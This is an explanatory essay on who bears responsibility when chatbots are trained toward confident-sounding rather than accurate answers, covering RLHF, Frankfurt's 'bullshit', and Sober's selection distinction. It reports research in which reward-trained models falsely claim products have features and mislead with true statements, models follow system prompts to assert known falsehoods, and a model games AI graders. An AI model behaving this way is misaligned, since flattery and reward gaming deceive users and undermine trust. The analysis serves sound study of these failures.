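# Who Is Responsible When AI Systems Are Trained to Sound Right Instead of Being Right

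## How a chatbot's answers are shaped, and by whom

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece by computing which piece is likely to come next. Chatbots often answer correctly, but they also make false statements in the same fluent, confident style, a fault researchers call hallucination. They sometimes show sycophancy too, agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Both faults arise partly from how companies build, test and sell the models. Many people contribute to that work, from the writers of web pages to the managers who approve a release. Which of them should answer for a false statement depends partly on what each did to make it likely, and partly on the philosophical question of what it takes to be responsible.

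In a small example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), researchers asked a widely used but unnamed chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers. It confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. When they asked for his birthday, it gave three dates, also all wrong.

At least two of the three titles given for the dissertation were wrong, but nothing in the wording showed it. The answers were high in assertiveness, which is how confident and authoritative a text sounds, whatever its accuracy. They were poor in calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements are right. When a well-calibrated chatbot says it is "90% certain" of each of a hundred answers, about ninety are correct. If it would give a different title each time it was asked, it says it is unsure. Calibration does not require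 knowing more. OpenAI points out that it takes much less computation than accuracy. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply answer a question in Māori with "I don't know".

People made choices at every stage of building the chatbot that raised or lowered the odds of an answer like the three titles, even though no employee typed those titles in. The first was the choice of training text.

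### Text and example answers

The developer, the company that trains the model, starts with pretraining. A program has the model predict each next word in an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next word more probable. Statements in the text are not labeled true or false. Some hallucinations start at this stage because patterns in text do not reveal rare, arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday.

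Most of the people who wrote a chatbot's training text wrote it for some other purpose and don't see how it is used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Other models generated the synthetic data, so there is no human writer to consult about it. Website operators can use a "robots.txt" file to ask Anthropic's crawler to stay away, but they have little other say. Anthropic's staff choose the mix, remove duplicates and filter the rest. They can inspect the text but not the questions users will later ask the model.

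A pretrained model continues text but has not yet been trained to answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on example answers, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes as ideal responses from humans or existing models. Whoever writes these answers sees the question and the developer's guidelines, but not what the model learned in pretraining. This could matter for a case like Kalai's. A conscientious writer looks up a dissertation and gives the correct title. If the model did not learn that title in pretraining, the example may teach it only that questions about dissertations are answered with a title.

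### How comparisons change the model

Raters then score or compare the model's answers, either for pay or as users pressing a feedback button. Their choices form the preference data, a record of which of two or more answers raters judged better. Anthropic engages paid workers for this through outside data work platforms, so there is another company between the rater and the developer. A rater sees a question, some answers and a set of instructions, but not what the developer will do with her choice or how much it will count.

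People cannot judge every answer that training will generate, so the developer fits a reward model, a second model that learns from the preference data to give any answer a score. The usual method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, $s_A$ and $s_B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to pick either. With a gap of one point, they pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and with a gap of two points, about 88%. To fit the reward model, a program adjusts it until its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

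Suppose raters compare a confident dissertation title with "I don't know", have no time to check the title, and prefer it 73 times in 100. The reward model then scores the title about one point higher. That score doesn't record why the raters preferred the title. Some may have believed it, and others may have felt that an attempt is better than none. The engineers who fit the reward model see the choices as rows in a dataset and mostly cannot tell these reasons apart, and the model goes on to score answers that no rater has read.

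Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the model. As OpenAI describes it, the developer gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more probable and lower-rated ones less so. In the invented example, each update makes the model slightly more likely to name a title and slightly less likely to decline. No step adds or corrects a fact about Kalai. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike anything the raters compared. The whole process, from comparisons to updated weights, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

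Training usually aims to raise an objective that combines the reward model's score with other reward signals, and staff decide how much each signal counts. OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules, and whether users like them. Suppose a flattering answer scores 5 for user approval and 1 for correctness, while a blunt one scores 2 and 3. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 6 to 5. If correctness counts double, the blunt one wins by 8 to 7, even though the raters' judgements are the same. The staff who set the weights see more of the training process than anyone else involved, but OpenAI still added a thumbs-up signal that probably helped make an April 2025 update of its GPT-4o model more sycophantic.

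### Raters that are not people

By 2026, human comparisons are one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and programming, developers often replace opinion with a script that compares the final number with a known solution or runs the code against a set of tests. Elsewhere, a language model judges the answer in place of a human rater and returns a score or a preference. Developers now publish long documents that can supply the criteria for these judgments. Anthropic aims its training after pretraining at the values in what it calls Claude's constitution, and OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. A person who drafts one sentence of such a document may affect more scores than any individual rater.

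OpenAI's Model Spec already contains a sensible rule for the dissertation question, which is that it is better to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. Whether the model learns this rule depends on who or what applies it. An AI judge that can't look up the dissertation may be swayed by a confident tone, just as a human rater who can't look it up may be. The judge was itself trained on pretraining text, example answers and preference data, so the habits of earlier raters can pass into a later model even if nobody collects new comparisons.

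A model can also become good at pleasing the judge specifically. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which might not be what the user wanted. This is one critic's impression, not a measurement, but it describes the risk well. When the judge is a program, there is no rater who could explain the preference, which traces back to the people who chose the judge and wrote its instructions.

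### Testing, release and resale

Developers evaluate a model before releasing it. In 2025, OpenAI said it runs candidate models through test sets, has experienced staff talk with them (informally, "vibe checks"), checks their safety, and tries them with a small number of users, whose ratings and usage it studies in aggregate. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house and also engaged outside evaluators, whose findings on the most serious risks inform its launch decisions.

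The managers who decide on a launch can in principle see results from every earlier stage, but they mostly see averages, and the choice of average can change which model looks better. OpenAI compares two of its older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini is two points ahead, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI complains that most public rankings use accuracy, which gives developers a motive to build models that guess. The people who design and publish these rankings therefore have some influence on models they don't work on.

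The last party is the deployer, which makes the model available to users. The deployer is often the developer, but it can also be another business. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the two models both in the company's own products and through its API, which lets other firms' software send requests to a model. A firm that uses the API typically writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that its customers do not normally see. The firm knows these instructions and hears its customers' complaints, but it cannot see the preference data or the reward weights.

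The developer and deployer can also produce a falsehood together. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models. When the harm seemed low, it more often followed instructions in system prompts to make claims it "knows to be false". In such cases the deployer asks for the false claim, while how readily the model complies results from the developer's training.

### How often chatbots err with confidence now

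Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models from many developers, tests factual recall with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. These figures do not mean that most of the models' answers are false, because the rate excludes questions answered correctly. Fuller figures are available for Claude Fable 5.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) tested in September on an earlier version of the questions. It got 67.2% right, the highest share the firm had measured, and had a hallucination rate of 72.6% on the rest. That is about 24 wrong answers for every 100 questions, on a test that is hard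 by design.

Other models do much better. On the current version, Artificial Analysis gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. A model could reach zero by declining every question, but Gemini 4 Carbon also has the highest net score, 54 on a scale where 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, the best models scored only slightly above 0. The rate can also fall without reducing accuracy. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. These differences suggest that how much confident error users get depends at least partly on what developers train for, and isn't simply fixed by the technology.

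Progress is less obvious in some narrower tasks. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examines the software packages that five models name when writing code. None of the five was among the strongest models of late 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages did not exist, and the best model of 2024 already had a rate of 3.6%. Martin Monperrus, a researcher, has asked many models about himself, a question much like Kalai's. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, produced two incorrect facts and Claude Opus 4.5 produced none. Qwen3, a Chinese model, replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name, which Monperrus accepts as correct, though not very informative.

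Sycophancy is harder to measure because researchers use the term for different behaviours. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user's account mentioned manipulation. Anthropic instead counted conversations in which people sought personal guidance from Claude. It found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to figures Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in May 2026. These figures, too, depend on an automatic classifier to identify sycophancy. In its system card for the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports marked improvement over Sonnet 4.6 on both sycophancy and hallucination.

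Someone who had cited one of the three dissertation titles would have trouble finding a person to complain to. If raters had favoured answers of that kind, they could say that they were choosing between two texts on a screen and could not check either. The engineers could say that they fitted the reward model faithfully to the raters' choices, and the managers that they released a model that did well on the standard tests. The designers of those tests never trained anything, and a business that built on the model took it as it came. Several parties shaped the answer, and each can blame another with some justification, but that does not settle whether any of them is excused.

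## What it means for an answer to be indifferent to truth

Knowing what was wrong with the three dissertation titles, besides being false, helps in deciding who should answer for them. People get titles wrong too, and some ways of getting them wrong are worse than others. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described one of these ways in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, and much of the debate about chatbots and truth starts from his account.

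Frankfurt's bullshitter says things without caring whether they are true. *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who tells a crowd that the people of their town make it the wonderful place it is. He has no idea whether this is true, and the town may owe everything to its natural resources. He also doesn't care whether the crowd believes it, as long as they think he is sincere. He hides from them that he isn't really trying to describe the town.

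Suppose four people at a conference all give the same wrong title for Kalai's dissertation. The first knows the real title and deliberately gives another, which is a lie. The second copied the title from a library catalogue with a misprint, which is an honest error. The third half remembers it and says "definitely", although she is right about six times in ten when her memory is this vague, which is overconfidence. The fourth has never heard of Kalai and makes up a plausible title to seem well read, which is bullshit.

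A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it, and people who are mistaken or overconfident are still trying to get it right. A bullshitter asked for the title of a dissertation gives an answer that has no connection with the dissertation, and he would still be bullshitting if he happened to guess the real title. Frankfurt considered bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are" because the liar at least pays attention to what is true.

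All four people gave the same answer in the same words, so the asker cannot use it to tell them apart. She would have to know how each came to give it. With a chatbot, that means looking at how people trained it and asking whether an account written for people with motives applies to a program.

### Whether a program can bullshit

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that the term applies to ChatGPT. They define bullshit broadly, as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his agenda, and soft bullshit if he doesn't.

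Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it has no intention of conveying truths, so it is indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, they would reflect what its designers built it to do, which is to produce convincing, human-like text. That is not the same as conveying truths, so it is still indifferent to them. Hicks and colleagues also count ChatGPT's correct answers as bullshit. They accept that it may be right more often than chance would predict, but point out that good human bullshitters also say many true things, because it makes them convincing.

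"ChatGPT is bullshit" suggests more tentatively that ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit. The paper argues that ChatGPT's training resembles artificial selection and that its function is to seem like a normal conversation partner. If such a function counts as an intention, ChatGPT intends to mislead people about what they are talking to.

Hicks and colleagues raise the objection that a rock also has no intention of conveying truths, yet nobody calls it a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text and appears to make statements, and that its design makes its bullshit effective in a way that the design of a pen or a dictionary does not. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument rest on how companies design chatbots. The missing intention can't be what makes ChatGPT a bullshitter, since rocks and pens lack it too. Design could also differ between models, because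 a developer that rewards correct answers is not designing chatbots only to be convincing.

Fisher also questions whether a chatbot says anything at all. Saying something normally requires an intention, which is why wind in the trees says nothing when it makes a sound like "shhh", and neither do stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi". If a chatbot has no intentions, it may not be a speaker, and then it says nothing that it could be indifferent about. Fisher therefore leaves minds out of her definition of what she calls mindless bullshitting, which is issuing a statement in response to a factual question "without having assessed that content for truth or falsity".

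On this definition, a chatbot can stop bullshitting. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT said it happened in the summer of 1992 and that Major emerged soaked and smiling. Asked the same question in November, it said no such incident was documented. Fisher's first impression was that ChatGPT had begun checking its answers, though she adds that other users could still get false stories from similar questions. She also describes guardrails that would clearly count as checks. A system could compare a draft with online sources before the user sees it, retrieve the answer from an outside source, or send a calculation to separate software. The sources need not be good, because a person who trusts a bad newspaper and repeats what it printed may be wrong but isn't bullshitting.

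Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) would rather judge the answer than the process that produced it. In his 2026 talk *Output first*, Wyatt sets out their reasons. Models that developers have tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent. The comparison with a human bullshitter also suggests that the program could have cared, which is doubtful. And if everything a chatbot writes is bullshit, the word doesn't separate its bad answers from its good ones. Wyatt proposes that a statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of that inquiry's aims. This definition covers a list of five nonexistent articles from ChatGPT, but not a referee's report from Claude that finds real flaws in a draft paper.

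This test helps someone decide whether to rely on an answer, but it is less useful for deciding who is responsible for it. All four people at the conference gave the asker a useless title, so all four answers are bullshit on Wyatt's definition, including the honest error from the misprinted catalogue. We have to look at how each person arrived at their answer to distinguish that error from the other three.

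Other critics question whether the word "bullshit" helps. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, asks when calling bullshit on a chatbot is a good idea, and says that one must first understand how these models work and what they produce. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that none of these earlier replies fully answers Hicks and colleagues on their own terms. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), he summarises his own answer, arguing that Frankfurt was making a moral point about people who pursue some ulterior motive with no regard for truth, and that the charge makes no sense without the motive. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true but isn't bullshitting, because he has no such motive, and neither do chatbots.

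The comparison with the actor works for a chatbot writing a story, but less well for one answering a question about a dissertation, because the person asking wants a fact and has no sign that she is watching a performance. Fisher's definition allows for this by covering only answers to factual questions. But Routledge is right that a program without motives can't deserve the moral criticism that Frankfurt aimed at people. If anyone deserves it, it is someone who built, sold or used the program.

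### When an answer depends on the truth

Routledge also argues that chatbots can track the truth indirectly. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) gives reasons to be less optimistic. The probability a model gives to a statement reflects how often similar statements appear in its training text. A high probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth, since a model can give a very high probability to a popular myth and a very low one to an obscure fact.

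These two positions are compatible because they fit different questions, and the same model's answers can depend heavily on the truth for one question and hardly at all for another. An answer is indifferent to truth if the process that produces it does not depend, or depends only weakly, on whether the answer is true. A rough test is to imagine that the fact had been different. If the capital of France were Lyon, many web pages would say so, and a chatbot trained on those pages would answer "Lyon". If Kalai had given his dissertation a different title, the chatbot would probably still have made up titles much like the three it gave.

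This test gives different results from Fisher's. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and a chatbot answers "Paris" without checking. Fisher would call this mindless bullshitting, because no part of the system assessed the answer. But the answer still depends on the truth, because the chatbot learned it from people who wrote about France. Now suppose a chatbot invents a person's biography and checks it against a website of invented biographies. Under Fisher's definition this is not mindless bullshitting, because the system did some checking, but the check does not make the biography depend any more on the facts of the person's life.

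Truth-indifference in this sense also differs from being wrong. A model that learned a false date from an otherwise careful encyclopedia gives a wrong answer, but through a process that usually depends on the truth. Truth-indifference is also distinct from overconfidence, although the two often occur together. If a model said "I'm only guessing" before each of the invented titles, it would be well calibrated, or close to it, but the titles would still be guesses.

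### Whose indifference it is

Frankfurt's politician both makes the statement and doesn't care whether it is true. With a chatbot, the speaker and the indifferent party may be different. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) attribute the indifference to the model, which they treat as an agent that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. They describe its "effective intent" as the outcomes it prioritises and its "effective belief" as how it represents reality internally. They contrast this with the view of Bergstrom and Ogbunu, who define a language model's bullshit by its designers' intent and deny that AI has beliefs in any meaningful sense.

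The user may also be the one who is indifferent to truth. Hicks and colleagues describe a student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT. He wants to convince the teacher and doesn't care whether the essay is accurate, so he is the bullshitter and ChatGPT is his "bullshit machine". This is plausible for the student, but not for someone who asks for Kalai's title because she wants to cite it. If she believes a false answer and passes it on, she has made an honest mistake, though perhaps a careless one.

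The designers seem a more promising source of the indifference, because they decide what training rewards. *The Polite Liar* (2025) locates the indifference in the reward. It argues that training on human preferences rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encode truth, so truth "carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in training pushes the model towards true answers as such. This explains how indifference could arise without a mind, but the claim is too strong for current practice, since OpenAI, for one, also rewards correctness. Even raters' preferences carry some information about truth when the raters can check the answer. The argument fits best where nobody and nothing in the process can check it, as with a question about an obscure dissertation.

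Hicks and colleagues settle on a looser claim. They think that, whether or not ChatGPT has intentions, there is clearly an attempt "somewhere along the line" to deceive people about the nature of the enterprise. They may well be right, but ChatGPT's answers alone don't show that anyone is attempting to deceive.

The people who write a chatbot's example answers, rate its answers and fit its reward model may all care about the truth, and the chatbot can still make up titles. Something similar happens in the children's game where each player whispers a message to the next. The last version can have almost nothing to do with the first, even if every player tries hard to repeat what she heard.

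The inference also fails in the other direction. A clerk who doesn't care when the trains leave can copy an accurate timetable, and his answers will depend on the truth as well as anyone's. So indifference to truth in an output doesn't entail indifference in a person, or vice versa. A company might also be indifferent as a group even if none of its employees is. Showing that a particular person didn't care requires evidence of what that person knew and did.

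Hicks and colleagues cite a concern that calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations" lets its creators blame the model instead of taking responsibility. Calling the chatbot a bullshitter carries much the same risk, since it also makes the program sound at fault.

### Measuring indifference

Liang and colleagues, who work at Princeton and Berkeley, also tried to measure the indifference. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model asserts with what they call its belief. To estimate the belief, they ask the model directly whether a statement is true, as a multiple-choice question, and record the probability $p$ that it gives to the option meaning "yes". They then record its explicit claim, $y$, as 1 if it presents the statement as true and 0 if it presents it as false. The index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two:

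$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average belief for statements the model claims are true, $\mu_0$ is the average for those it claims are false, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it claims are true. An index near 0 means claims closely follow beliefs, and an index near 1 means the two are unrelated.

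Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant whether each of four televisions has a certain feature. The table shows the assistant's beliefs and four ways it might answer.

| | Belief | Sincere | Eager | Unrelated | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television A | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Television B | 0.7 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Television C | 0.3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Television D | 0.1 | no | no | yes | yes |
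| Correlation | | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Bullshit Index | | 0.05 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.05 |

In the sincere case, the average belief is 0.8 where the assistant says yes and 0.2 where it says no. The standard deviation is about 0.316 and half the answers are yes, so the correlation is $(0.6 / 0.316) \times 0.5$, or about 0.95. The lying assistant gets the same index as the sincere one, because it has to follow its beliefs to contradict them. This matches Frankfurt's distinction, and it means a low index doesn't guarantee honesty. Nor does it guarantee accuracy, since a model that sincerely reports false beliefs also scores near 0.

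The formula also fails for an assistant that says yes to every television. Such an assistant is about as indifferent to truth as an assistant can be, but its index is undefined because the formula requires an average over "no" answers and it never gives one.

### The shopping experiment

In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues have a model act as a shop assistant. A customer is choosing among three products and can see only their prices. The assistant also has a table of each product's features, in which some entries may be blank. The customer asks for a particular feature, such as a type of screen.

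The researchers took 1,200 of these scenarios and made three versions of each by changing what the table showed about the cheapest product. In one version the product had the feature, in another it didn't, and in the third the entry was blank. They chose the cheapest product because the assistant can please a customer most by claiming that it has the feature she wants.

They ran the 3,600 scenarios on two Meta models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback aimed at the user's immediate satisfaction. The trained versions came from the group's earlier work on giving feedback in hindsight. Another language model then judged whether the assistant had said in each reply that the product had the feature, said that it didn't, or left the matter uncertain. The table gives the percentage of replies in which the assistant said the product had the feature.

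| What the assistant's table showed | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Entry is blank | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

Before the extra training, when the table had no entry for a feature, Llama-3-8b usually said it didn't know whether the product had it. Afterwards, it said the product had the feature in more than four out of five such cases, and in about two out of three cases where the table showed that the product lacked it. In one example, a customer wanted a microwave oven with a quick-start button. The table listed the button for two ovens and had no entry for the third, which was the cheapest. The original model said the feature wasn't clearly specified for that oven. The trained model said all three had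 the button and recommended the cheapest.

The trained model still claimed the feature more often when the product had it, but the association between fact and claim was weaker than before training. Liang and colleagues measured it with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and found that it fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Dependence this weak counts as truth-indifference, and here it came from a change in what training rewarded.

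Liang and colleagues conclude that training made the models uncommitted to reporting the truth more than it confused them about what was true. When the researchers compared claims with measured beliefs, the trained models asserted that products had features far more often, even where they gave a low probability to the feature being there. The beliefs changed much less than the claims, though the researchers give no single figure for how much. They report that the Bullshit Index on the original scenarios rose from 0.379 to 0.665, which means that the correlation between belief and claim fell from about 0.62 to about 0.34.

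The training achieved its aim, with more than 80% of the trained model's replies receiving the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. A customer who can see only the prices cannot tell that a pleasing answer is false, so she can reward it even though she cares very much whether her oven has a quick-start button.

### Misleading without saying anything false

Some of the damage came from language that was misleading but not necessarily false. Liang and colleagues also had an AI judge look for four kinds of it: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering, or using true statements to mislead. All four became more common in the shopping scenarios after training. Paltering rose most, by 57.8%, and unverified claims rose by 55.6%.

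For example, a customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, a fine filter that helps people with allergies. The original model correctly named one at $302. The trained model recommended one at $268 that "may meet your requirement", and praised its price and bagless design. It left out that its table didn't specify the filter.

The researchers compared each kind of language with how well the customers' purchases turned out. After training, the loss associated with paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, nearly doubled from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale of customer benefit, while the loss associated with unverified claims stayed about the same. A test that only counts false statements would miss the kind of answer that hurt these customers most.

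The increases were much smaller outside the shopping scenarios. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, each of the four forms rose by about 8% to 10%, and on political questions by about 4% to 10%. The shopping scenarios were designed so that pleasing the customer conflicted with telling her the truth, so one would expect larger effects there.

Instructions alone could have a similar effect. When the researchers told existing models to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, all four forms became more common. Unverified claims rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A deployer could put such an instruction in a system prompt and make a model more misleading after its developer has finished training it.

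### How far the results reach

The two models that received the extra training were small and old by the standards of late 2026, with about 7 and 8 billion weights and dating from 2023 and 2024. Their training also aimed only at immediate satisfaction, unlike OpenAI's, which used a mix of reward signals. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding satisfaction alone can make a model's claims depend less on the facts, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in a current commercial chatbot.

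The measure of belief is rough too. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of a first word or digit may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. In the shopping scenarios, the judge could also classify a claim as uncertain, but the question about belief allowed only yes or no, so a model with no information about a feature had no option to answer "unknown."

The paper's indexes for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, 0.952 and 0.987, are high but hard to interpret. The tests used only scenarios in which the assistant had been given unfavourable information, and measured whether it disclosed it. If a model believed nearly all of that information, its beliefs would hardly vary, so the correlation could be close to zero, and the index close to 1, whatever it disclosed. The paper also lists a correlation of −0.48 beside the index of 0.952, but its formula would give 0.52, so a decimal point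 is probably misplaced.

Human judgements only partly supported the AI judge. Liang and colleagues asked 1,200 people to look for the four kinds of misleading language, with ten people judging each case. Their agreement with one another ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the majority in 70% to 90% of cases, and in all cases where at least eight in ten people agreed. In a second study, 300 people saw the judge's reasoning first and mostly accepted it, but the researchers concede that seeing it probably influenced them. These doubts matter most for the findings on paltering and the other three kinds of misleading language. Deciding whether a reply says that an oven has a button is simpler, though neither study tested the AI judge on that task.

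Nobody appears to have replicated the study or its index. The closest later work is *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026), in which researchers told three models to tell the truth, lie or bullshit on multiple-choice questions. All three picked the correct answer at least 99.9% of the time when told to be truthful, but they behaved very differently from one another when told to bullshit. They generally wrote the least reasoning before truthful answers and the most before lies or bullshit, depending on the model. Because the models were asked to bullshit, the results provide little evidence about indifference that training produces without such a request. But the truthful answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are inherently indifferent to truth, since an instruction was enough to get the correct answer almost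 every time on these questions.

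## What it means to select for confidence over accuracy

A customer who gives a top rating to a shop assistant's false claim about a microwave oven may want only the truth about the oven, but her rating helps make such claims more common. To work out what raters, engineers and managers contribute to confident errors, we need to separate what they want from what their choices reward. We can use a distinction that philosophers of biology developed for natural selection, which has no aims.

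### Sober's sieve

The philosopher Elliott Sober explained the distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), using a toy. The toy is a closed container of balls with several disks across the inside, each with smaller holes than the disk above. The large balls are red, the medium ones yellow and the small ones green. If the balls start at the top and you shake the toy, the red ones stay there and the green ones reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls, but the selection is *for* small size, because a small ball painted red would also reach the bottom.

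In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) repeats his original definition that there is selection for a trait if and only if having it causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. More generally, there is selection for a property when having it causes things to survive, and selection of a property when it survives only because it accompanies the property that was selected for.

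Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that natural selection cannot favour one of two traits that always occur together. Every animal whose heart pumps blood also has a heart that makes thumping noises, so selection keeps both. Sober replies that "selection for" is a claim about causes, and that an experimenter can test it by separating the traits. The experimenter could muffle a heart while letting it pump, and see how the animal fares. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two linked genes. Separating traits is much easier in chatbot answers, since anyone can delete "I'm not sure, but" from an answer and leave the rest alone.

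Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also pointed out that someone sifting flour wants the smallest pieces, while someone panning for gold wants the largest. Sober agrees that the user's goal determines whether we call the toy's result selection for being small or for being large. But no goal could turn it into selection for colour. Similarly, a developer can decide that its training should produce accurate answers, but this doesn't determine whether its rewards respond to accuracy or to tone.

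### What a rater wants and what she responds to

Suppose Ana rates answers by looking everything up and picking the correct one. If correct answers tend to sound more confident than wrong ones, the answers she picks will also sound more confident on average. This is selection for accuracy, because accuracy is the reason she picks an answer, but only selection of confidence, because the added confidence is a side effect.

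Ben has to choose between two answers and has no time to look anything up. He picks the one that sounds surer, because in his experience people who know something usually sound sure. He would change his choice if someone swapped the tone of the answers, but not if someone swapped their facts. So Ben selects for confidence, even though he cares only about accuracy. His choices favor accurate answers only to the extent that confidence and accuracy go together.

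Confidence and accuracy are related, but only weakly. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that when models hedged without being asked to, the hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and the unhedged ones 40.2%. Someone who took one correct and one wrong answer at random from that study and picked the more confident, tossing a coin for ties, would pick the correct one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. That rate could differ when both answers are to the same question, as they are in preference data. It could also fall during training, because a model can learn to sound sure without learning more facts.

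One could also describe Ben as selecting for signs of knowledge. *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction* (Goode and Griffiths, 1995) warns against using the distinction to choose between complementary descriptions. The two descriptions of Ben are complementary, since he looks for signs of knowledge by looking at the wording. But confidence and accuracy are different, because an answer can have either without the other.

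### Two tests

Confident answers may score higher than hesitant ones because they are longer or more often correct, so comparing average scores alone can't show whether a rater or a reward model selects for confidence. *RATE* (2024) therefore defines an attribute's effect on a reward model as the expected change in reward when the attribute changes and everything else about the response stays the same.

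A *matched test* compares equally accurate answers that differ in confidence. One answer might be "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the capital of Australia is Canberra". If a rater usually prefers the more confident answer, confidence is influencing her choices.

Only a *conflict test*, which compares a confident wrong answer with a hedged right one, can show selection for confidence over accuracy. For example, a test could compare "The capital of Australia is Sydney" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the capital of Australia is Canberra".

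Suppose a rater gives an answer 3 points for being correct and 1 for being confident. In a matched test with two correct answers, the confident one wins by 4 to 3. In the conflict test, the hedged right answer beats the confident wrong one by 3 to 1. Now suppose she gives 1 point for being correct and 3 for being confident. The confident answer still wins the matched test, by 4 to 1, but the confident wrong answer now wins the conflict test, by 3 to 1. The matched test has the same winner in both cases, so it can't show which property matters more to her.

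A preference for confidence isn't always a fault, either. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets out how a reward model that can judge a question should rank the possible answers, where $r$ is the score:

$$r(\text{confident, right}) \ge r(\text{hedged, right}) \ge r(\text{hedged, wrong}) \ge r(\text{confident, wrong})$$

Under this ranking, a confident answer should beat a hedged one when both are right, because hedging makes a correct answer less useful, and should lose to it when both are wrong. The paper finds that real reward models often don't follow this ranking because they are biased against hedging.

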